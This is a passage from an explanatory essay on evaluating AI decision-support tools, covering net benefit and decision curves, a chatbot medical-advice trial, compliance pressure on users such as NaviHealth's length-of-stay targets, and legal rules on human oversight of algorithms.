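| Accuracy | 94.2% | 81.0% |

Tool A looks far better on accuracy, but a tool that answered "no biopsy" for everybody would also beat tool B, with 90% accuracy, even though it would never find a cancer.

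Net benefit weighs the errors by the user's own decision threshold, t:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

TP is the number of cancers found, FP is the number of false alarms, and n is the number of patients. A user with cost ratio r has a threshold t of 1 / (1 + r), so t/(1 − t) equals 1/r. A false alarm therefore cancels out one nineteenth of a found cancer for the man with a 5% threshold, and a quarter for the man with a 20% threshold.

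| User's threshold | Tool A | Tool B | Biopsy for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.059 | 0.081 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.056 | 0.045 | −0.125 |
| 50% | 0.042 | −0.090 | −0.800 |

A policy of no biopsies has a net benefit of zero, so a negative figure means a user with that threshold would be better off without the tool. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains that net benefit is measured in true positives. For the first man, tool B has the same net benefit as a test that found 81 cancers per 1,000 patients with no false alarms.

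Tool B finds 30 more cancers than tool A but also gives 162 more false alarms, or 5.4 for each extra cancer. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is more than 5.4 times as bad as a needless biopsy, and so has a threshold below about 16%, should prefer B.

Tool A always scores higher on accuracy because accuracy ranks tools in the same order as net benefit at a 50% threshold. At that threshold t/(1 − t) is 1, so net benefit is (TP − FP)/n. Accuracy is this figure plus the share of healthy patients, here 0.9. A hospital that selects by accuracy therefore chooses as if all its patients considered a needless biopsy as bad as a missed diagnosis. The first man will get tool A's "no biopsy" without learning that the hospital rejected a tool that suited him better.

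Other users can act on only a few cases, however many the model flags. A hospital with ten free intensive-care beds needs to know which ten patients to admit, and a good ranking of the other patients won't help it. Shmueli (2019), in *Lift Up and Act! Classifier Performance in Resource-Constrained Applications*, explains that a less accurate model can be better at identifying the top few cases. Lift measures this by dividing the share of true cases among the top-ranked people by the share in the whole group. Shmueli cites a survey of the ACM Digital Library, a large computer science archive, which found 98 papers that used lift or a closely related measure and 57,310 that used other common measures.

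### Testing for a range of thresholds

A model that displays a risk can serve users with different thresholds, so a single net benefit isn't enough to describe it. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed plotting net benefit for every threshold in a range. At each threshold t, the evaluator counts patients who score at least t as positive and calculates the net benefit. The curve shows for which users the model is better than treating everyone, treating no one, or using a rival model.

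A more familiar statistic, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with cancer gets a higher score than one without. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't reveal distorted probabilities such as those from weighted training. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes two prostate cancer models, one of which had the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but was not well calibrated. A doctor couldn't choose between the models from those two facts alone.

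*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 32 performance measures. It found that all eleven measures that score yes-or-no classifications, including accuracy, are improper at the thresholds that usually matter in medicine, meaning a model can score better with wrong probabilities than with the true ones.

The main example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps doctors choose between conservative and more advanced surgery. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, there were 23% more malignant tumours than ADNEX had predicted. Correcting the probabilities improved log loss but reduced accuracy. The corrected model found more of the malignant tumours but also raised more false alarms. At a cost ratio of 1, where both kinds of error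 count equally, the extra false alarms outweighed the extra tumours found.

ADNEX also shows that a model with a high AUC may be of little use to a particular user. Its AUC was 0.91, but at a threshold of 10% its net benefit was 0.44, and the formula above gives 0.43 for advanced surgery on every woman. Nearly half the women in the sample had a malignant tumour, so somebody with a low threshold had little to gain from any model.

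Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every evaluation report the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit over a range of thresholds, and the spread of predicted risks among patients with and without the disease. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), makes the same recommendation. They add that good discrimination and calibration do not justify using a model in practice, because neither accounts for the harm that errors cause.

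This improves on accuracy, but someone still has to choose the range of thresholds. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a range of 5% to 40%. Vickers and colleagues stop their prostate example at 20% because they consider it unreasonable for any patient or doctor to demand a higher risk of high-grade cancer before accepting a biopsy. The chart therefore leaves out a man whose threshold is 25%. Most urologists might agree that his threshold is unreasonable, but that is a judgement about values, and the evaluators make it without asking him. They also define preference as how the doctor values the outcomes for a given patient, often after a discussion with him, so the patient's own view counts only if that discussion takes place.

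If the best tool depends on the threshold, as it does with A and B, they would usually conclude that a tool's benefit is unproven or that it suits only some preferences. That conclusion doesn't help a hospital that has to buy one of the two. But if A and B are the same model with different cut-offs, the hospital could ask for the underlying risk score and let patients apply their own thresholds.

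### The same model with people using it

Net benefit still describes the model alone, because the calculation assumes that everyone who scores above the threshold gets the biopsy and nobody below it does. Doctors and patients sometimes ignore a score, misread it, or follow it when they shouldn't.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. The 370 comparisons used different scales, so the researchers converted them to Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

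People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). This second baseline is slightly high, because the better of two measured scores is sometimes better by luck. Against this baseline, the effect was −0.27 for decisions between fixed options and 0.19 for creating things such as text or images, though the latter was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

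The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination was better than either (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). The clearest illustration is a set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

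| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A buyer who knew only that the AI was 73% accurate could not have predicted either figure in the last column. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they can't confirm this from their data. Showing users the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

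The experiments varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular tool. According to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, most of the studies in the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis gave people little chance to find out when the AI was reliable, which may make them unlike ordinary work. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. Explanations were associated with good results when participants also got this feedback and with bad results when they didn't. The studies differed in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive. But a doctor who has used a tool for a year and seen the biopsy results might do better with it than the average participant.

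### The Oxford trial

Members of the public who ask a chatbot about their symptoms usually get no such feedback. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well these users do. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home, and revised them until all three agreed on the right level of care, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might involve. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to read scenarios, choose the level of care, and name the conditions they had considered. Some had help from one of three language models, chosen at random. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

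The models did well when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly:

| | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the doctors' level of care, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. All the groups identified the right level of care about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between them.

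The middle column shows that two things went wrong. First, the models were less likely to identify the right condition when they depended on a user to describe the symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. Second, even when the model did mention a relevant condition, the user often left it out of the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

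Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without real users would have predicted the problem. They gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams on the same conditions. Models sometimes scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario where fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. The team also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

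The participants were imagining their symptoms, and a frightened person might describe real pain more fully or less. The models date from 2024, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it's unclear whether their users will. More medical knowledge probably wouldn't have helped much in this trial, since the models could already name a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but better questions from the models might have.

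The trial matters for user autonomy because participants kept complete control over the decision and still weren't better informed. They could ask anything and ignore any answer, but they lacked a good way to tell which suggestions deserved their attention. An exam score for the model doesn't measure whether users can make that distinction.

### Asking users to guess, or to rate their trust

Including people in a test helps only if they do what a real user would do. Researchers who study explanations of AI decisions have often given participants an easier task, such as guessing what the model will decide, or have asked them how much they trust the model.

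*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared these shortcuts with real decisions. In the first experiment, 183 people saw 24 pictures of plates of food, were told how much fat each plate contained, and had to guess whether a simulated AI would put it above or below a certain percentage. In the second, other people saw the same pictures without the fat content and had to decide for themselves whether each plate was above or below that percentage, in some conditions with the AI's advice. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanations either showed similar plates with known fat content or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

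People preferred and trusted the similar plates when guessing the AI's answer, but the list of ingredients when making the decision themselves. Yet the decision-makers were better at noticing the AI's mistakes when they saw the similar plates. A company that chose its display by asking real decision-makers which one they trusted would have picked the one that made errors harder to spot. If it had used ratings from the guessing task, it would have picked the better display, but only by luck, because those ratings didn't measure how well people catch errors in a real decision.

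Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. Someone guessing the AI's answer must study the explanation, while someone deciding about the food can skip it to save effort. That fits the results, though both experiments used paid online workers and a low-stakes question about fat. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when its explanations were misleading as when they were truthful. So a high trust rating may mean that the user can't see what is wrong with the model.

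### When disagreement counts as error

All these tests require a ground truth, which is clear for some questions. For example, a hotel review is either fake or genuine, and a user who disagrees with the record is mistaken. The ground truth is less clear when the recorded answer is itself a recommendation.

Suppose that 100 patients each have a calibrated 8% risk of cancer. An expert panel thinks anyone above 5% should have a biopsy, and the evaluators use its verdict as the ground truth. Seventy patients want a biopsy at an 8% risk and accept. The other thirty understand the risk but would want a biopsy only if it were higher, so they decline. The evaluators record 70% accuracy. If the company then replaces the risk with a red "biopsy recommended" and all 100 patients accept, accuracy rises to 100%, and the evaluators would count this as an improvement even though the change displaced thirty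 people's judgement.

Switching to the pathologist's findings doesn't solve this. Only eight of the 100 patients have cancer, so declining a biopsy is "correct" for the other 92, and now most of the people who accept one look wrong. To judge whether the patients decided well, an evaluator would have to compare each decision with that patient's own threshold, which neither record contains.

In the Oxford trial, the researchers accepted any condition that any of the four doctors had listed, but only the one level of care on which the other three doctors had agreed. This may be part of why the models scored about 95% on conditions and 56% on level of care. But the questions also differ, because identifying possible illnesses is a matter of prediction, while deciding whether to see a doctor today or next week also depends on how someone weighs a wasted trip against a small chance of serious harm.

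Bean and colleagues revised each scenario until the experts agreed, because they wanted cases in which a trained professional would have no doubt. They had good reason to do this, since someone who responds to a brain haemorrhage by lying down is making a mistake, not expressing different values. They also reported overestimates and underestimates of urgency separately, because the consequences differ. But their revisions removed the cases in which reasonable people would choose differently, where a user's own judgement matters most. A model that does well on the remaining cases could still push everyone towards one answer on the others.

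The same caution applies to the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They report that people made an AI's decisions worse, meaning further from the answers or quality scores that each experiment's designers had chosen. They say their conclusion holds only for the aspects of performance that the researchers studied.

### Testing decisions and outcomes instead

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that an agency changes its policy when it adopts a predictive tool, and that evaluators should study the change as they would any other policy change. Besides checking whether the tool's predictions are right, they would look at how it changes officials' decisions and what then happens to the people those decisions affect. The most direct way to measure these effects is to give the tool to randomly chosen caseworkers and compare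 them with the rest.

Such studies have shown whether people use a model's output and whether outcomes improve, which a test of the model alone cannot show. In one large trial, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that a data-driven student advising system raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. An observational study of a Wisconsin system that predicts which pupils will drop out found little or no effect on their success.

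A tool can even do harm while its predictions look good. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose that with intensive treatment 60% of younger patients and 40% of older ones survive a disease. A model predicts these rates correctly, and doctors stop giving the treatment to anyone whose chance of survival is below 50%. Survival among older patients falls to 10%. If the two groups are the same size, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.77, because age now separates survivors from non-survivors better. Once the builders retrain the model on the new records, it will predict 10% survival for older patients and be well calibrated too. But for every 100 older patients, 30 will have died who would have survived with the treatment, and some would surely have wanted it at a 40% chance of survival.

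The main objections to testing outcomes are practical. Such testing is expensive, and Liu and colleagues note that many public bodies lack the data and staff even to build their own tools. These bodies buy tools from vendors and rely on the vendors' performance figures, which may come from a different population than the one they serve. When outside researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

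The objection that testing is too expensive is weaker for decisions than for outcomes. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in all. The doctors' and researchers' time must have cost far more, but a company with the money to train a medical chatbot can afford such a study.

Delay is harder to avoid. A university may learn after six years that its advising system worked, but it may have replaced the system by then. Even the Oxford trial, which had no follow-up, finished collecting data in October 2024 and was published in February 2026. An agency that waits for proof may also be withholding a useful tool. It could introduce the tool to one group at a time, in random order, and use the groups still waiting as the comparison.

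Some outcomes are never observed. If a patient declines a biopsy, no pathologist examines his tissue, and if a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether he would have come back for trial. Random assignment helps because evaluators can compare the whole group that had the tool with the whole group that didn't. But they need an outcome they can observe for everyone, such as death from cancer within ten years, which brings back the delay. If they use a quicker measure, such as the number of cancers found, they are relying on a proxy again.

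Evaluators also have to decide which outcomes count. A university that measures success by graduation will record a failure when a student leaves for a job she prefers. Likewise, a "biopsy recommended" screen that reduced cancer deaths in a trial would count as a success whether or not the patients knew about the tool's threshold and agreed with it.

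## What happens when users are judged by how often they follow the model?

A hospital that buys a tool can also use it to evaluate its doctors. Managers might count each doctor's overrides, audit the files of doctors who override more often than their colleagues, or set productivity targets that leave no time for a second look. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) mentions public agencies that make staff write a justification and get a supervisor's approval before they depart from a risk score. Even without such a rule, a doctor may worry that if she overrides "biopsy recommended" and the patient turns out to have cancer, his lawyer will use the override against her.

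The doctor sees the same screen and still makes the final decision, but disagreeing with the tool now counts against her, possibly even when she is right.

### The cost of an override

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, put this cost into a mathematical model. A designer builds a tool that displays one of two recommendations, which in the biopsy example are to have the biopsy or to wait. The user sees the recommendation, adds information that the tool lacks, and decides. Designer and user agree on how bad each kind of error is, but the user suffers an extra loss, Δ, if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. When the screen shows "biopsy recommended", her decision threshold falls from c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN) to

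c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN + Δ).

Suppose the patient, the doctor and the hospital all think a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, so all three favor a biopsy when the risk of cancer is above 10%. The tool estimates the patient's risk at 12% and displays "biopsy recommended". The doctor knows that the abnormal blood result behind the score came from an infection that has since cleared, and she correctly puts the risk at 6%. Counting a needless biopsy as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.94 units from a biopsy and 0.06 × 9 = 0.54 units from waiting. Overriding the tool would therefore reduce the patient's expected harm by 0.40 units.

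Now suppose that being blamed for a missed cancer would be as bad for the doctor as ten needless biopsies. If she skips the biopsy, she has a 6% chance of being wrong, so the expected harm to her from blame is 0.60 units. That is more than the 0.40 the patient would gain from skipping it, so she orders the biopsy. Her threshold is now 1/20, or 5%, which would suit somebody who thought a missed cancer was 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, though nobody involved thinks that.

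A fixed burden on every override can have the same effect. If the doctor has to fill in a form and call a supervisor, and minds this half as much as a needless biopsy, the burden of 0.50 again exceeds the gain of 0.40. Blame and paperwork affect her differently when she is certain. If she knew that the patient had no cancer, she would have no blame to fear and would override the model. But if she minded the paperwork more than a needless biopsy, she would order the biopsy anyway.

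McLaughlin and Spiess also derive the effect from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, so it can arise without managers or lawyers. If the doctor treats the recommendation as her reference point and feels losses twice as strongly, she acts as if Δ were 9. Her expected extra cost is then 0.54 units, and she still orders the biopsy.

Decision-makers usually face less blame for too much caution than for too little. A doctor who orders a needless test is seldom sued, and a judge who detains a harmless defendant is unlikely to be criticised, because nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released. Users therefore have more reason to fear overriding a cautious recommendation than a lenient one.

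In the model, a larger extra loss makes users follow recommendations more often and makes their decisions worse, even by the designer's own standard. If the extra loss is large enough, a poor tool can lead to worse decisions than no tool, because the doctor disregards her own good information to follow it. Without the extra loss, a recommendation that she interprets correctly can't make her decisions worse on average, because she is free to ignore it.

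### Why withholding some recommendations can help

Suppose 100 patients have a risk score of 12%. By examining them, the doctor could tell that half have a risk of 6% and half have a risk of 18%. If the screen shows "biopsy recommended" for all of them, and she is penalized half a unit for each override, she follows the recommendation every time. If the screen shows nothing for borderline scores, she has nothing to override and applies the shared 10% threshold herself.

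| What the screen shows | Needless biopsies | Cancers missed | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Biopsy recommended" | 88 | 0 | 88 |
| Nothing | 41 | 3 | 68 |

Withholding the recommendation spares 47 people a needless biopsy, but three others have a cancer that the recommendation would have caught. The total counts each missed cancer as nine units, so withholding the recommendation is worthwhile by the standard that everyone here accepts. Withholding it helps because the tool is least useful in borderline cases, where the doctor's own information can change the decision. For patients with a score of 60%, withholding the recommendation would probably do more harm than good.

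McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if users face no penalty when the screen is blank, the designer can choose when to leave it blank so that the final decisions are at least as good as those of the tool alone or the user alone. The designer can also show the more distorting recommendation less often, for example only above 15%. In their model, this helps when the extra loss is small and some technical conditions hold.

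Showing "12%" without a recommendation would preserve more information, but a doctor who knows the hospital's 10% threshold may read the number as an instruction. In that case, hiding some scores can still improve decisions, even though it leaves her less informed.

These results are theoretical and don't measure how large the extra loss is in a real hospital. They also assume that the doctor understands what a blank screen means. A more serious limit for user autonomy is that decisions in the model are evaluated by the designer's cost ratio. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that if the user's ratio differs, pressure to comply may improve decisions from the designer's point of view, but in that case the pressure also displaces the user's judgement. If the pressure comes from a form, the hospital could abolish the form instead of hiding the score.

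### The NaviHealth targets

The best-documented example of a compliance target comes from NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer. NaviHealth manages nursing-home care after hospital stays for patients with Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older Americans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, predicts how long each patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing the patient with six million earlier ones.

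Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, investigated NaviHealth through internal documents and interviews with current and former employees. Case managers collected a patient's records, ran the algorithm, and either pressed for more care or recommended that the insurer stop paying. A physician reviewer at the company made the final decision.

According to the documents, case managers in 2022 had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023, the company tightened the target to less than 1%. The target applied to the combined stays of all a case manager's patients. One case manager had 27 patients, and the algorithm had just predicted 17 days for one of them. If all 27 had the same prediction, their combined stays would be predicted to last 459 days, with a margin of less than five days. One patient who needed another week would put the case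 manager over the target unless somebody else left early.

Such a target would be hard to meet even with a good algorithm. Suppose its predictions were right on average but individual stays typically differed from them by eight days. The total for 27 patients would then typically be off by about 42 days, and the case manager would miss the target almost half the time by chance. She can control how often she asks for an extension, but not this chance variation.

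Managers also audited records of conversations with patients. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and former case manager, said her supervisor told her that too many of her patients were filing appeals. Former employees said that missing the length-of-stay target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Lynch said NaviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork. A training document suggested that if a nurse thought it was unsafe for a patient to leave, the case manager should ask why this patient would be any different from similar ones.

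Several former employees found the algorithm useful for understanding what patients were likely to need, but objected to turning its prediction into a deadline. In McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, the target resembles a fixed cost of deviation, because an extra day counted against the case manager whether or not the patient needed it. The target also pushed case managers to end care sooner, whereas ordinary fear of blame would have favoured keeping a frail patient in care.

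The predicted length of stay was also a proxy. Ziad Obermeyer, who had studied the algorithm trained on health costs, told STAT that length of stay also depends on family support and on what patients can afford. Case managers who met the target were therefore partly matching patients' stays to what earlier patients could afford.

UnitedHealth denies that NaviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives staff an incentive to do so. It says medical directors make the decisions to deny coverage, using Medicare's criteria. A NaviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several measures, that the company based it on company-wide data, and that supervisors did not apply it to individual patients. But case managers might have done so themselves to protect their jobs.

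### What the court case has established

The target's existence is not seriously in dispute, since the spokesperson described its purpose. Ross and Herman also found denials that judges had overturned. In 2020, for example, the algorithm predicted a 15-day stay for Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, stopped paying soon after the predicted date, and she stayed for nearly three months. A judge ruled that the insurer had to pay in full. The ruling shows that she was entitled to the care, but not that the algorithm caused the denial, and it came before the documented targets. The claim that staff cut off necessary care to meet a target still depends on employees' accounts and internal messages, and the company rejects it.

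Families made broader allegations in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in November 2023. They allege that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate doesn't show how many of the other denials were wrong, and it is a mistake to call it the algorithm's error rate, as some people have.

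In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed part of the case in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reported that federal law ruled out most of the claims. The claims for breach of contract and breach of an implied duty of good faith survived. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explained that the court had separated the denials from the question of whether the insurer's use of AI complied with its contracts. If the families win, they will have shown that UnitedHealth broke its promises about how it makes decisions, but not necessarily that particular patients needed more care. Pappas (2025), a lawyer for UnitedHealth, asked in March 2025 for permission to seek reconsideration or clarification of the ruling.

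In March 2026, a magistrate judge in the case ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how it built nH Predict and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. Over the summer, the case moved towards a decision on whether the families can sue on behalf of all affected patients. That decision and any trial were still to come when the article was published.

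### Judges who ignored their tool

Officials can also introduce a tool that hardly anyone uses. In 2020, Pennsylvania instructed its criminal courts to consult a new sentencing tool. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges and eight other officials and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. They called it "useless" and "a non-thing". The state's initial analysis had found no effect on sentencing.

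The tool adds up points for characteristics such as age, gender and prior convictions. If the total indicates a low or high risk of reconviction, the judge sees the words "Additional Information", which means she should consider ordering a report on the defendant's background. Otherwise, she sees "NA". An earlier version showed the score and how it compared with other people's, but the state's sentencing commission removed both after more than 100 mostly hostile public comments.

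Pruss attributes this resistance to counties' different habits in ordering reports, the commission's changes to the tool, and the poor information judges received about it. She argues that existing explanations, which focus on distrust of algorithms or fear of automation, do not account for this case because even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised the tool. Only 15 of the 86 judges she approached took part, and she thinks they were probably more familiar with such tools than most, so her sample is less likely to exaggerate how many judges ignored the tool.

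The Pennsylvania case shows that an official instruction doesn't guarantee compliance. It is weaker evidence about what happens under real pressure, because judges seem to have faced few consequences for ignoring the tool, and "Additional Information" gave them little reason to change their minds. Pruss also cites field studies by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin in which police officers and legal professionals feared that new tools would be used to monitor their performance. They responded by dragging their feet and entering data that made the systems useless. A manager who tracks compliance may therefore get more data, but some of it may be bad.

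Pruss notes that the tool may have created extra work for probation staff and lengthened some defendants' pretrial detention, so the judges' freedom did not necessarily help defendants.

### Laws that require a human decision

Many laws try to protect people by requiring a human to take part in decisions. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful".

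The best-known restriction is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Read literally, this lets an organisation avoid the restriction by having an employee approve every output. Regulators have tried to prevent this. Under British guidance, a decision can still fall under Article 22 if a person has merely "rubber-stamped" it.

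In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan, had argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. If only the bank's step counted as a decision, an applicant might be unable to get an explanation from anyone, because the bank doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

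This test depends on more than who signs the refusal. Somebody still has to establish how strongly the bank relies on the score, and a high rate of agreement isn't enough to establish this, as with the doctor who never overrode her tool. Article 22 also permits automated decisions when the person consents, a contract requires them, or another law authorises them. In those cases, the main safeguard is often a right to ask for human intervention, so the quality of the human review matters again.

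Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with that quality more directly. It requires builders to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or reverse an output. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had delayed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

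Article 14 doesn't mention performance targets. An employer could let case managers reject the prediction and then rank them by how rarely they do. A lawyer could argue that those employees lack real authority, but the text doesn't settle the point. The American rules that took effect in January 2024 leave a similar gap. Medicare Advantage insurers must consider each patient's circumstances, and regulators say that a predicted length of stay can't be the only basis for ending care. A case manager with a 1% target can still follow the prediction and comply with these rules by adding a sentence about the patient's progress.

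### Does the right to override protect anyone?

Green argues that these policies have a more basic problem than loopholes because people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. People accept wrong outputs and reject right ones, and explanations or training don't reliably help. By requiring human oversight, governments make flawed tools look safe and shift the blame from the leaders who bought a tool to the employees who use it. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, though the department's leaders had chosen a system that he said was wrong 96% of the time.

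One of Green's main examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so judges have no reason to use one that is acceptable only when it changes nothing.

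Some guidance uses disagreement as evidence of real oversight, and treats a decision as automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. This can also distort judgement, because requiring disagreement puts users under the same kind of pressure as requiring agreement. If a tool gives the right yes-or-no answer in 95 of 100 cases and reviewers must override ten to show their independence, at least five of those overrides will be wrong.

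The main reply to Green is that people with a right to override can catch errors that would stand if the tool decided alone. Green himself cites a study of child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania who overrode many erroneous scores, and Pruss describes research in which screeners reduced the racial disparity that an algorithm would have produced. Other studies find that overrides often make decisions worse. But a case manager who knows that a patient still needs intravenous antibiotics can use that information to correct a prediction only if she has the authority to override it.

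Review after the decision can also catch errors, but only for people who ask for it. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded, correcting roughly 307,000 denials. If a fifth of the unappealed denials were wrong, about 563,000 errors went uncorrected, nearly twice the number corrected. Green makes the same point about rights to human intervention, which require people to seek help after a decision has harmed them.

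Green wants government agencies to justify a tool in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then to obtain public approval. This would be slow and wouldn't cover private insurers, but it would put the burden of proof on the people who choose the tool and set the targets. The evidence would have to come from realistic working conditions, because a trial in which staff can override the tool freely is a poor guide to how they would act when managers count their overrides.

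## How can one measure whether a user's judgement was displaced?

An agency that wanted the evidence Green asks for could start with its own records of what the tool recommended and what the official decided. But those records can look the same whether the official learned from the score, delegated the decision or never heard about the threshold. Displacement depends on why a decision changed, so researchers have to find out what the user would have decided without the tool, and whether the tool gave her information to weigh or replaced her standard with somebody else's.

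### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the tool's advice. If a doctor's decisions match the tool's advice for 90 of 100 patients, her agreement fraction is 90%. But she might have made 85 of those decisions anyway, in which case the tool changed only five. The switch fraction measures how often the user drops her first answer and adopts the tool's. Here it is 5% of all her decisions, or a third of the 15 in which she and the tool initially disagreed, so a reader needs to know which total a study used.

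Counting how often users change their answers requires a first answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should. In 20 of them, participants answered alone, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. Committing to an answer might make people stick to it, so Fogliato and colleagues, in their rearrest experiment, showed some participants the AI's recommendation from the start and others only after they had answered. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reports that they found no clear differences in accuracy or error rates. Outside experiments, a busy doctor often sees the AI's score before she has formed a view, so the hospital has no first answer to compare with her decision.

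Lai and Tan measured trust by how often people agreed with an AI when judging whether hotel reviews were genuine. People agreed more often when the AI gave them more information, and their decisions improved because it was much better at the task than they were. With a poor AI, the same increase in agreement would have made their decisions worse.

### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far a user moves towards the advice:

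weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of cancer at 30%, sees a tool's score of 70%, and settles on 60%. She has moved 30 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the tool's, so the weight of advice is 30/40, or 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the score and 1 if she had adopted it.

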